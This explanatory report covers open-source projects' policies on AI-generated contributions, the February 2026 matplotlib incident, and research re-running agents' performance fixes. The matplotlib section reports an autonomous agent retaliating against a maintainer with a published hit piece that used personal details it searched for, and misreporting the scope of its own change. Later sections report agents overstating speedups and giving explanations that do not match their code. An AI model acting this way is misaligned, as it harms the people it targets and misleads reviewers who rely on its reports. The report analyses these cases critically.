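| Forbids AI-written comments and discussion | 27.8% |

Projects with a policy usually accept AI-assisted code if a person understands it and takes responsibility for it. *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) sets out this approach for Fedora, a version of Linux. Contributors may use AI, but they must take full responsibility for the result and disclose when AI produced a significant part of it.

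Almost twice as many projects ban AI-written conversation as ban AI-written code. Maintainers ask questions partly to find out whether the sender understands the change, and they can't learn that from an answer generated by the agent that wrote it.

Projects' disclosure rules conflict, so even a careful agent could break one. Hora and colleagues found that RustPython's policy calls for an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message and forbids "Co-authored-by", which coding agents commonly add. Apache Kafka accepts either. The maintainers of requests, a Python library, tell contributors to remove any line that credits a language model as co-author. No default suits all three, so an agent has to read each project's rules.

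Outright bans are less common. The video downloader yt-dlp forbids AI tools for any kind of contribution, and the programming language Zig bans all text and code from language models. Numba, which speeds up Python code, has a narrower ban. Its *AI Tool Use Policy* accepts AI-assisted work but bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. Numba also bars AI from issues labelled as good first tasks for newcomers, and the plotting library matplotlib similarly keeps easy tasks for people.

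These documents show what projects say they'll do, but they don't show how consistently projects do it. They are also very new. Of the 92 separate AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 date from 2026, and projects had already revised about half of the 92.

Rules that depend on disclosure can also penalise contributors for being honest. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, says he sent a small bug fix to the game engine Godot and disclosed that he had used AI. Godot rejected it under its guidelines. His team had already used the fix in production, along with roughly 60 to 80 other improvements that it now keeps in its own copy of Godot. The same fix might have been reviewed if the contributor had hidden the use of AI. De Icaza sympathises with Godot's need to protect its volunteers,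 but argues that projects should judge whether contributors understand and have tested their work.

### Projects that closed to outside code

A few projects have stopped accepting code from outsiders. GitHub made this easier in February 2026 by adding settings to turn pull requests off or limit them to people with write access (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026).

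tldraw, a company that makes drawing software for the web, still said in its *Contributing* guide in November that it was not accepting external contributions. People can report bugs, request features and link to example code. *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026) explains how one of the company's own tools contributed to the problem.

Steve Ruiz, tldraw's founder, had a command that turned a hasty note about a bug into a detailed issue written by Claude. If the note was too vague, Claude sometimes described a bug that didn't exist or proposed a useless solution. Ruiz could spot and close these issues, but outsiders used agents to submit pull requests fixing the imaginary bugs. In the past, nobody would have put serious work into such a poor issue. An agent that treats every open issue as a request for code will also try to fix bugs that don't exist.

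Ruiz's larger argument is that outside code may have lost its value even when it is good. A simple formula shows why:

expected saving = p × w − r

An outside request saves maintainers pw − r hours on average, where p is the share of requests the project can use, w is the hours the maintainers would need to make the change themselves, and r is the hours they spend reviewing each request. Suppose half the requests are usable, a change takes five hours to write, and a review takes one. Each request then saves 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 hours on average. If the maintainers can use an agent to make and check the same change in one hour, they lose an average of half an hour per request. Even if every request were usable, reviewing them would save no time.

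The formula leaves out what maintainers learn from a pull request. De Icaza values pull requests because, in his experience, each comes from a user who hit a real problem and cared enough to fix it. Projects closed to outside pull requests try to keep that information while declining the code. MacManus (2026) reported in September, in *PRs NOT Welcome*, that Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every external pull request and converts it to an issue if it reports a bug or proposes a fix, or to a discussion if it requests a feature.

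Some maintainers then give the work to their own agents. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests in late June. Vercel set up agents to reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them before a person decides whether to merge. Four weeks later, the company said, these agents were writing 25% to 35% of merged pull requests. A Vercel engineer said in a video that the team could learn to trust a particular agent setup by watching how it performed on one kind of bug. The team can't do that with an agent that a stranger has configured.

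### Can agents take over the reviewing?

De Icaza's experience is more encouraging than Lamb's. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests SwiftTerm receives involve AI. The early AI-written fixes he found in other people's copies of the project hid symptoms without solving the underlying problem, but over the past year AI-assisted changes have started "landing in the right ballpark". Before reading a patch closely, he has both Claude and ChatGPT review it, and they find design flaws and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace. If the contributor stops responding, he may finish an important fix himself.

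This is one maintainer's estimate for one library, whose contributors seem to be mostly its users. Lamb also wants pull requests from users. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026), he puts users first because they know which changes are useful and have a reason to keep working until the code is right. The two maintainers agree more than the titles of their pieces suggest, but DataFusion also receives many requests from people who may never have used it.

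Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents should replace compulsory human review for most changes. In this view, agents can find defects, enforce style, explain the code and keep a team informed faster and more cheaply than people, while human reviewers can't keep up with agents' output, so their approval becomes a formality. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, and code for which someone must be legally responsible. Faster reviews could also help newcomers to open-source projects who now wait weeks.

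The paper presents no new experiment. It acknowledges that an agent may miss the mistakes it tends to make when writing code, and suggests requiring several different models to agree. But the harder problem for DataFusion and tldraw was deciding whether a change was worth having. A reviewing agent can check that a patch fixes the bug described in an issue, but if that bug is one of Ruiz's imaginary ones, several agents could agree and all be wrong.

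*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software firm that expanded automated review and had set out to double its output with AI. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise reflects company-wide trends, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI use was linked to about a 1.5-fold increase.

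The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, although the number of reversals per developer grew because developers made many more changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results count against the fear that faster output must quickly lead to broken software.

The total number of requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on about 21% of requests, down from 39%. Tracking reversals and quick fixes can miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, so the study can't rule out a loss of quality.

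The firm also had advantages that an open-source project lacks. Its developers were colleagues with shared goals, and a reviewer could expect the author to be there the next week. The results suggest that a company can double its output without an obvious rise in failures, but they don't show how a volunteer should handle 12 requests from a stranger.

### Newcomers and filtering by sender

Maintainers who can't read every pull request have to choose which ones to read, and the sender is the easiest thing to check. In the October post, Lamb gives priority to requests from users of the software, earlier contributors, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history, and to requests that other contributors have approved. He used to favour newcomers, because the project needed more people to write code and teaching them was an investment. Now the stream of new requests leaves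 established contributors waiting weeks for a reply.

Lamb admits that this creates a problem for newcomers, who need reviews to build a track record and a track record to get reviews, but he is confident that motivated people will find a way.

The note-taking app Joplin announced in *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* that it would close newcomers' pull requests without review. A developer who described himself as experienced had added a way to save YouTube videos with their transcripts and improved the tool that saves web pages. Joplin closed his requests immediately. He objected that with this rule Joplin was telling every genuine contributor their work wasn't wanted, and suggested a checklist, an automated first review and a group of volunteer reviewers.

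The maintainer replied that such requirements wouldn't work, because people who wanted a line on their CV would use an agent to meet them. He had reviewed hundreds of these pull requests and said the problem was older than AI. He said people who cared about Joplin usually made themselves known on the forum or in issues, and the team could now write most small features itself. He disliked the restriction and thought it went against the spirit of open source, but he had to consider his time and mental health.

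The reply is convincing about checklists, since an agent can tick any box, but less so about genuine newcomers. The developer didn't know he should introduce himself first, because he found the announcement by accident after he had done the work. A notice where people open pull requests would have spared him the effort and taken the maintainers almost no work. Joplin also made an exception for translations, which its automated checks can mostly handle, so a project can restrict some kinds of contributions and still accept others.

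Maintainers who filter by sender may also reject correct work on purpose. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes three AI-written pull requests that fixed spelling and grammar in code comments. The sender had barely used GitHub for years and had no known connection to the project. The maintainer considered the changes correct and harmless, but closed all three without comment to avoid rewarding people for sending trivial fixes. In a dataset, these would appear as three good patches rejected without explanation.

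Other projects filter newcomers' pull requests by how the code was written. The mypy project, which develops a tool that checks Python code for type errors, closes pull requests from new contributors if a language model wrote most of the code with little human input, although it lets established contributors use the same tools. It wants newcomers to become long-term contributors who understand the code. Webpack gives a similar reason in its policy: passing a maintainer's feedback to a language model doesn't help anyone learn.

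A gentler approach is to close unsuitable requests automatically with a message that lists each problem and how to fix it, so newcomers can try again without taking up a reviewer's time. Wiles, a member of the steering council of the web framework Django, says this has worked surprisingly well there.

Nobody has measured how many good contributors these rules drive away. Hora and colleagues call for research on this, and say it is unclear whether bans and limits on newcomers are sustainable. People who give up are hard to count because many never open a pull request.

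GitHub plans to let projects automatically lift the cap for people who meet certain conditions, such as having an older account or a previous merge in the same repository. That would help newcomers whose first change is merged. It would also give people who want to send many requests more reason to submit a typo fix first, since one merge could lift their cap.

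## A faster function refused at matplotlib

In February 2026, an AI agent sent a small speed improvement to matplotlib, the Python plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the task was meant for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. Most rejected agent pull requests have little or no explanation on record, but here the maintainer, the agent and eventually the person running the agent all wrote about what happened.

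### Issue 31130

To draw a line, a plotting program may need to turn a list of horizontal positions and a list of vertical positions into a table with one row for each point. Matplotlib built such tables with column_stack, a function from the numerical library NumPy. For two plain lists, stacking them as rows with another function, vstack, and then swapping rows and columns gives the same table. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post by the agent under its online name, explains why the second method is faster. column_stack has to interleave the two lists in memory, while vstack copies each list as a single block, and the swap changes only how the program reads the result.

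Shambaugh had found this improvement himself. He measured it, described the solution in issue 31130 and labeled it "Good first issue". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts, he says that this took longer than changing the code would have. He wanted to give a beginner an easy task with a real effect, and to help that person through the process of contributing.

### Pull request 31132

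The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun and used the account crabby-rathbun, opened pull request 31132 on 10 February. It ran on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers to run agents with little supervision.

*First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) describes how the agent first wrote a script that replaced all 52 uses of column_stack, across 20 files, with vstack. The build failed almost at once. The column_stack function can attach a single list to a table as an extra column, but vstack needs inputs of matching shape. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. In its post the next day, it mentioned only three replacements in three files.

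The first post also gives a wrong rule for joining two tables. According to NumPy's documentation, column_stack places tables side by side unchanged, but the agent's substitute would also swap each table's rows and columns. If both tables were square, the result would have the right dimensions but the numbers in the wrong places, so the program might not report an error. The narrowed patch passed the tests, so it probably avoided such cases, but a careful reviewer would still have had to check each replacement.

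Shambaugh closed the request without a technical review. He wrote that the account's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that "this issue is intended for human contributors" (Longterm Wiki, *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*, 2026). Tim Hoffmann, also speaking for the project, added that matplotlib expects whoever runs an agent to review its code.

### The attack and the apology

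On 11 February the agent published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", a post of about 1,100 words. It had found at least seven merged performance improvements in Shambaugh's GitHub history and presented them as proof of hypocrisy. In the passage Shambaugh reproduces, the agent accused him of closing the pull request because he felt threatened, and called this "insecurity, plain and simple". It also searched the web for personal information about him and stated invented details as fact.

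The agent, Rathbun, linked to the post in a comment on the closed pull request and told the maintainers to judge the code, not the coder. The comment drew 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down, by Longterm Wiki's count. Rathbun wrote "research is weaponizable" among the lessons in its log of the day's work.

Shambaugh replied in the thread that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off for now. He explained the project's reasons, told the agent it should have asked for clarification if it disagreed, and said that whoever had deployed it was responsible for its conduct. Later that day the agent apologised, calling its earlier response inappropriate and personal, and published another post admitting that it had broken the project's code of conduct. The attack stayed online after the apology, and the agent kept submitting changes to other projects.

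### The operator

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its job was to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and blog often about the work. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

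The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it only to act more professionally, then left it running for days.

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. The operator's copy described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, to push back when it was right, and not to "stand down". It also said not to be an asshole. The operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines were added, so the agent may have written them.

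Nobody has been able to verify this account. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, though Shambaugh gives evidence for each. Records show that the GitHub account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and Shambaugh places the attack eight hours into that stretch. But the operator could have sent messages at any time during those hours, and no message logs are public. Willison (2026) also noted that an operator can trivially prompt an agent into this kind of behaviour while staying in full control.

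### What 7.45 microseconds are worth

The agent advertised a 36% speedup, from 20.63 microseconds per call to 13.18. A microsecond is a millionth of a second. The two times give three different numbers:

- Time saved per call: 20.63 − 13.18 = 7.45 microseconds
- Reduction in time: 7.45 ÷ 20.63 = 36%
- Speedup: 20.63 ÷ 13.18 = 1.57

A commenter called nimble pointed out on a discussion forum that the agent had confused the reduction in running time with the increase in speed. The new code takes 36% less time, which makes it 57% faster. Nimble also noticed that the agent had copied the figures from the issue. The agent complained that Shambaugh had merged his own 25% improvement and refused its 36% one, but the 36% also came from Shambaugh's benchmark.

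A program would have to make about 134,000 of these calls to save one second. *mplot3d plot_surface performance*, a discussion on matplotlib's forum, gives times for three-dimensional surface plots from 5.58 milliseconds for a coarse surface to 537 milliseconds for a fine one. Saving 7.45 microseconds once would shorten the first by 0.13% and the second by 0.0014%. This comparison is rough because the plot timings come from a different part of the library and probably a different computer.

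The saving could matter in a program that makes the call constantly. An animation that updates 100 lines 60 times a second, with one call per update, would make 6,000 calls a second and save about 45 milliseconds, or 4.5% of each second. A user might notice this if the animation was already lagging. The agent's posts report timings only for the function, though, not for drawing a complete plot.

Matplotlib's maintainers discussed the improvement further and decided they didn't want it from anyone. Shambaugh reports that they concluded the gain was "too fragile / machine-specific" to be worth the effort. He doesn't give the measurements behind that conclusion. One possible weakness is that the faster method leaves the two lists in separate blocks of memory, so a later step that needs each point's two positions together may lose some of the time saved.

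### The maintainers' reasons

In the thread, Shambaugh described the code's speed as one goal among many, including review burden, trust, communication and community health. Some of these reasons are more convincing than others for this patch.

The teaching purpose is the strongest reason for the refusal, because Shambaugh had spent more time writing the issue than he would have needed to write the faster code himself. Merging the agent's version would have used up the exercise without teaching anyone who might come back to help. The agent wrote that it wanted more good first issues "to build experience", but Shambaugh called the effort of teaching wasted on "ephemeral" agents, whereas a beginner who learns how matplotlib reviews code may still be there in a year.

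A reader of Shambaugh's second post, commenting as John, objected that this reason is hard to reconcile with the later decision. If maintainers wouldn't have merged the change from anybody, a newcomer who took the task would also have wasted their effort and might have been angrier. Another reader replied that a person could at least have learned from the feedback. Both have a point. The maintainers hadn't yet rejected the optimization when Shambaugh closed the request, so he wasn't inconsistent, but they had offered beginners a task before deciding whether they wanted the result.

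Not every maintainer thinks that teaching newcomers is part of the job. ezyang (2026) tells maintainers that helping people get started is optional, that standards are higher now, and that newcomers can learn an unfamiliar project by asking an endlessly patient AI agent. A project that takes this view has less reason to reserve easy tasks for newcomers. Matplotlib had chosen to reserve them, and its own volunteers give up the time this takes.

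Review burden is a weak reason for refusing this patch, which changed a few lines and passed the tests. Reviewing it would probably have taken much less time than the argument, which ran to more than 180 comments before the maintainers locked the thread. Review burden is a better reason for a general rule. Shambaugh describes a surge of low-quality contributions made with coding agents, and maintainers would save no time if they had to inspect each one to decide whether it deserved a review.

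As for trust, Hoffmann's request for a human reviewer turned out to be reasonable. By the operator's account, the agent worked with very little guidance, so probably nobody had checked the patch before matplotlib's volunteers saw it. The maintainers also couldn't tell who would be responsible if the patch broke something. The later attack shouldn't count as a reason for the closure, because nobody could have foreseen it.

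### "Judge the code, not the coder"

The agent argued that a performance improvement is worth the same whoever wrote it. The attack shouldn't discredit that argument, which many people find persuasive. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link directly to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the full thread.

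A patch saves users the same microseconds whether a stranger, an agent or a maintainer wrote it. Judging the patch alone also protects contributors from prejudice, and earlier cases suggest this protection has some value. At crewAI, a two-line deletion stalled when Devin proposed it but was accepted in minutes when a person did. At matplotlib, as with de Icaza's fix for Godot, openness also counted against the contributor, since Shambaugh identified the agent from its own website.

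John's version of the argument was more practical. He said the maintainers could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the change for its doubtful performance. That would have given the agent less to complain about. But the maintainers would have had to assess the performance first, even though they already had grounds to close the request, and an agent told not to stand down might have disputed the benchmarks instead.

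The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that contributors are owed a review. Somebody has to spend time judging a patch on its merits, and the diff doesn't show whether the contributor understands the change or will help maintain it. Even if the argument were right, it wouldn't support merging this patch, because the maintainers turned the optimization down when they considered it apart from its author.

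### Two separate failures

The agent's first mistake was submitting work where the project didn't want it. Shambaugh told it that reading the comments on the issue or the project's guidelines would have shown why Matplotlib wasn't accepting AI contributions there. The guidelines may have been less clear than he suggested. In its 2025 *Contributing guide*, Matplotlib asked people who used AI to understand their changes and be able to explain them, and described good first issues as especially suitable for new contributors. The guide didn't mention agents working on their own. Shambaugh says that by February the policy required a human who could show they understood any new code. By June, Matplotlib had stated explicitly that agents may not open issues or pull requests or post comments, and that AI-generated pull requests on good first issues will be closed.

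This first failure was minor and common. If the agent had accepted the closure, Shambaugh would have lost a few minutes, and few people outside the project would have heard of the incident.

Retaliating was a separate failure from ignoring the project's rules. If matplotlib had welcomed agents and then refused the patch because its gain varied between machines, the agent would have broken no rule by submitting it, but it could still have searched Shambaugh's history and published the same attack. An agent can also ignore a project's rules repeatedly and leave politely each time. The operator's order to find bugs and open pull requests encouraged the rule-breaking, while "don't stand down" and the habit of telling the agent to respond on its own encouraged the retaliation. The advice to act more professionally dealt only with the retaliation, and it came too late.

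A score based on speed would not have reflected either failure. A program that timed the old and new functions on the benchmark in the issue would have returned 1.57, and the tests would have passed. Both results would have been the same if a beginner had written the patch with Shambaugh's help, and nothing the agent did after Shambaugh closed the request could have changed them. A record of merges would show only that matplotlib closed request 31132 without merging it, which is also all that cal.com's record shows for the Devin request that nobody answered.

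## Whether claimed speedups hold when re-run

One of Matplotlib's maintainers had timed the faster function, so they could debate what it was worth. For most performance fixes from agents, maintainers have only a figure in the description or an argument that the new code does less work. Two research teams have rebuilt and timed such fixes. Qi and colleagues timed 53 from their study of merge decisions, and Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026), in *Below the Stopwatch*, timed 82 from a later version of AIDev. Many of the gains were smaller than claimed or absent, and some changes made the software slower or altered its results.

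### Why speed is hard to measure

A program's running time varies from run to run, while a test of correct behaviour usually gives the same result. Other programs compete for the processor, and the processor's speed changes with its temperature. Qi and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Mytkowicz and colleagues, which could turn an apparent speedup into a slowdown just by changing the order of a program's parts in the finished file or the amount of text in its environment settings. On rented cloud machines, Laaber and colleagues could detect a 10% slowdown only if they ran both versions on the same machine in random order.

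According to *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026), performance engineers commonly recommend running a program at least 30 times, but EffiBench and Mercury, two benchmarks of the speed of AI-written code, run each program once per task.

Repetition helps less when a program changes speed as it runs. Languages such as Java and JavaScript usually run on a virtual machine, which translates the busiest parts of a program into fast machine code as it runs. Developers therefore discard the first timings as warm-up and measure the rest. Barrett, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold*, tested whether this works. They ran small, well-known benchmark programs 2,000 times in a row and repeated this in 30 fresh starts, rebooting the computer before each one. At most 43.5% of the combinations of program and virtual machine consistently settled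 at their top speed. Some slowed down over time and others never settled. *Towards effective assessment of steady state performance in Java software* (2022) reports that developers also often misjudge when warm-up ends.

Even a repeatable timing applies only to the input tested. In java-util, a library of Java tools, an agent changed a compact map to find keys by binary search instead of checking them one by one. Binary search needs sorted keys and halves the remaining range at each step. It cuts the maximum number of comparisons from 600 to ten with 600 keys, but only from four to three with four keys, and each step takes more bookkeeping. Qi and colleagues found the new version 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys but 9% slower on four, the number in the pull request's own test. A maintainer would need to know how many keys people store in these maps to decide whether the change is an improvement.

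A real gain can also disappear inside a larger program. If a function takes up a fraction f of the total running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program's speedup is:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If an agent makes a function ten times as fast, but the program spent only 5% of its time in that function, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.95 + 0.005), or about 1.05. Even if the function took no time at all, the speedup would be barely higher.

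Programmers therefore ask whether code is on a hot path, a part of the program that runs often enough to account for much of the total time. In the thread on Copilot's rejected fix for Skyrim's graphics, the reviewer who had questioned the saving also asked the repository's owner, "did you have any evidence this was a hot path?" Timing only the data lookups that the fix avoided couldn't have provided that evidence, but a profile could have, because it records where a running program spends its time. Sehgal and colleagues found that agents cited a profile in only six of 1,343 performance pull requests.

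### Re-running rejected fixes

Qi and colleagues sampled 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions included a measurement. Seven wouldn't run, three because they needed a live database and four because they belonged to very large Rust projects. For the other 23, a Claude Opus agent set up the old and new versions of the code in an isolated environment. It could see the pull request's text and claimed figures, but not its outcome.

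The agent used the workload named in the pull request or, failing that, a test or benchmark that the fix had added. In 16 cases it had neither and wrote a small workload itself. It ran the workload three times on each version, and the researchers compared the medians. They counted a claim as reproduced if the fix achieved at least half the claimed gain:

measured speedup − 1 ≥ ½ × (claimed speedup − 1)

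A claim of doubled speed counted as reproduced if the measured speedup was at least 1.5x. Devin's claim of an 85x speedup at cal.com would have needed a measured speedup of 43x. Claims without a number needed 1.2x. Any improvement below the required speedup counted as partly reproduced.

Six claims were reproduced, four were partly reproduced and 13 failed. The median speedup was 1.02, or almost nothing.

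Six of the 13 failed fixes made the code slower. In opteryx, a database query engine, a change meant to apply a query's row limit earlier made one query 80 times slower. A cache in an add-on for the 3D program Blender made a benchmark 57 times slower. That pull request included before-and-after profiles, but both came from the same branch, so comparing them couldn't have revealed any effect.

Five more made no measurable difference. One of these, in softmaple, was supposed to split the program into smaller files for loading, but the diff didn't contain that change, and the old and new builds were identical. Another fix crashed. The last ran 1.95 times as fast, but the code didn't include the reordering the agent described, so the researchers didn't count it.

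Some rejected fixes worked very well. One in sift cut memory allocations per operation from 218 to 27, and one in kibo made a chart redraw 37 times less often. But two of the ten fixes whose claimed speedups were at least partly reproduced broke something. One of them made browser-use, a tool that lets agents operate web pages, 1.19 times as fast, but the tool then found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a test page.

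Three runs are too few to establish a difference of a few percent, though they can reveal an 80-fold slowdown. The workloads are a bigger concern because the agent wrote most of them, and a small invented input may miss the conditions under which a fix helps. Qi and colleagues call this experiment a pilot and don't treat 13 in 23 as the failure rate for rejected fixes in general.

### Re-running merged fixes

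The researchers used a stricter procedure for the merged fixes. They selected 30 of the 216 merged fixes that had changed a test file, choosing ones they could build and run without a network, database, graphics processor or user interface. Eleven were in Java, seven in Python, six in TypeScript, four in Go and two in Rust.

They tested each fix at three sizes: the size in the pull request's test, one 10 to 100 times larger, and either the size in the agent's claim or the largest that was practical. At each size they started each version 12 times, in the order old, new, new, old. This order cancels out a steady drift in the machine's speed because the old version goes first and fourth and the new version goes second and third, which gives both the same average position.

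A fix passed if it made the code at least 5% faster at the largest size, by a statistically reliable margin. If the agent had claimed a specific speedup, the confidence interval around the measured speedup also had to reach the claimed figure.

Of the 30 fixes, 18 passed, three improved speed by less than the agent had claimed, six showed no significant gain of at least 5%, and three made the code slower. The agent had claimed a specific speedup for only ten of the 30. Four of those ten reached the claimed figure, three fell short, and three showed no gain or a loss.

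The results depended heavily on size. Eight fixes made the code slower at one of the three sizes, and five of the 18 that passed helped only at the larger ones. The failure rate may overstate the rate for merged fixes in general, because the selection favoured small, self-contained changes. Gains from such changes are especially likely to vanish when a virtual machine makes the same optimisation automatically or when surrounding code takes most of the time.

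The researchers also generated tests for the lines each fix changed and ran them on both versions. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten cases the difference was intended or harmless, but the other 14 fixes changed behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. Ten of those 14 failed or gave a different result on input the function was supposed to handle.

The java-util search was one of them. It could miss a key inserted in descending order, a bug the project later fixed. Two other changes affected access. In a permissions library called rbac, a failed condition in one role could hide a permission inherited from another. In AGI-Alpha-Agent-v0, a per-client rate limit stopped holding back a throttled client once more than 1,024 clients were active. The pull requests' own tests included none of the inputs that exposed these problems.

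### Why the two groups can't be compared

In the experiments, 60% of merged fixes passed and 26% of rejected claims were reproduced. These figures don't show that maintainers can recognise a good optimisation, because the experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of selection | Description included a measurement | Fix changed a test and was practical to run |
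| Workload | Mostly written by the agent that ran the fix | Same operation at three sizes |
| Runs of each version | 3 | 12 at each size |
| Standard for success | Half the claimed gain, or a speedup of 1.2 if no number | At least 5% faster, and up to the claimed number if any |
| Succeeded | 6 | 18 |
| Partly succeeded | 4 | 3 |
| Failed | 13 | 9 |

A fix that makes code 10% faster and comes with no specific claim would pass in the merged group but count as only partly reproduced in the rejected group. The merged group's standard can also be the stricter one. If an agent claims a 2x speedup and the researchers measure 1.6x, the claim counts as reproduced in the rejected group but would fall short in the merged group, unless the confidence interval included 2x.

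Qi and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from the difference. They propose applying the three-size procedure to a random sample of both merged and rejected fixes, which nobody has done yet.

### Faster for a different reason

Sehgal and colleagues asked whether a change made the code faster and whether the agent's explanation was right. If an agent says that a program now reads a file once instead of 2,000 times, the operating system should receive fewer requests to read it. They matched each kind of explanation with signals such as the number of read requests, then recorded those signals while running the old and new code.

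The researchers used pull requests that changed Python code. For each one, a Claude Code agent built the old and new versions and wrote a workload without seeing the pull request's description, so the claimed speedup couldn't influence the choice of workload. The researchers also timed the old version against itself to see how much timings varied on the machine. They counted a change as faster only if the median time fell by at least 5% and every run of the new version was faster than every run of the old one.

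Of the 82 changes, 32 made the code faster, 28 made no clear difference and 22 made it slower. The workload's output changed in 42 cases, although some of these differences were as minor as a new default or error message.

At least one expected signal appeared for 28 of the 32 faster changes. This supports the agents' explanations less than it seems, because half of the 28 matched only on hardware counts, mainly the number of instructions the processor carried out. Almost anything that makes a program faster reduces that number. It fell for 88% of the explanations agents gave for faster changes and for 77% of the explanations they didn't give.

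One Copilot change sped up iPhotron, a photo manager, but for a different reason than the one Copilot gave. Copilot said the program would load pictures on demand and no longer slow down deep into a long list. The running time fell from 2.60 seconds to 2.28, but the program made 3.5 times as many requests to the operating system and used about 1.3 times as much processor time, spread over 32 threads (parallel strands of work) instead of 19. On a busy computer, that extra work could cancel out the speedup.

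These results are preliminary. One repository supplied up to 15 of the 82 changes. An agent that hasn't seen the claim may also write a workload for the wrong part of a large pull request, which would make some useful changes look ineffective. The researchers didn't separate merged changes from rejected ones, so we can't tell from these results whether maintainers chose well.

### What agents offer as evidence

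Agents now offer evidence or argument for their performance claims about as often as people do. Peng and colleagues found some form of validation in 82.3% of agents' performance pull requests and 80.6% of human ones. However, they counted a reasoned argument as validation, so these figures include many changes that nobody had timed.

| Pull requests with validation | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
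| Benchmark as the main evidence | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Reasoning about the code as the main evidence | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Any performance figure reported | 50.9% | 52.4% |

By the end of the study, agents relied on benchmarks about as often as humans did. In the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of the agents' validated pull requests and 49.4% of the human ones. A year later, the shares were 60.1% and 58.7%.

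The researchers didn't run any of the code, and they warn that agents may have learned to write convincing benchmark reports without measuring performance any better. Their earlier pilot, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), describes a pull request with a claimed 7,400-fold speedup but no benchmark code. Without that code, a reviewer can't repeat the measurement or tell whether the agent made it.

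Agents and people also tend not to report the downsides of their optimizations. A cache normally saves time by using more memory. Peng and colleagues examined 96 pull requests that added caching or buffering and reported a gain in speed or data access. Only 17 also reported higher memory use. The proportion was almost the same for agents and people.

Sehgal and colleagues found fewer benchmarks, in 16.5% of their 1,343 pull requests. Another 26% had tests, which they counted separately, and 57.3% had only reasoning or no evidence. These figures cover only Python changes and are shares of all the pull requests, not just those with validation. In their re-runs, 8 of the 14 changes backed by a benchmark were faster, compared with 12 of the 38 backed only by reasoning. The difference favors benchmarked changes, but the groups are too small to establish that they are more likely to be faster.

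A performance test in the pull request should be stronger evidence than a number in the description, because anyone can rerun the test. Qi and colleagues found that 37% of agents' fixes changed a test file, but only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. About a third of those used a toy workload.

Some of the tests couldn't detect the problem they were written for. In request 6060 to rsbuild, a tool for building web applications, Copilot rewrote a function that finds the folder shared by a list of file paths. It added a test that fails if the function takes more than 100 milliseconds on 100 paths. The old code took about 41 microseconds:

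100 milliseconds ÷ 41 microseconds = 100,000 ÷ 41 ≈ 2,400

The old version therefore passes easily. If a later edit made it 2,000 times slower, it would still pass.

To protect an improvement, a test's time limit has to lie between the old time and the new one. That is easy for a gain as large as the one Devin claimed at cal.com. But if a fix cuts the time from 41 microseconds to 30, the limit has to be so tight that ordinary noise on a test server could make the test fail at random. Timing both versions in the same session would be more reliable, as would counting something steadier than time, such as memory allocations.

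Problems like rsbuild's were common among the 30 merged fixes that the researchers re-ran. For 28 of them, the pull request's own tests could run on the old code, and in 17 of those cases the tests passed. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code because of its performance. Three of the nine fixes with a performance check delivered the claimed improvement, compared with 15 of the 21 without one. This sample is too small to show that performance checks are useless, but reviewers still have to read what a test checks.

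### Which kinds of optimisation projects accept

If maintainers rarely have a trustworthy measurement, they may prefer changes whose benefit they can judge by reading the code. The evidence on types of optimisation fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

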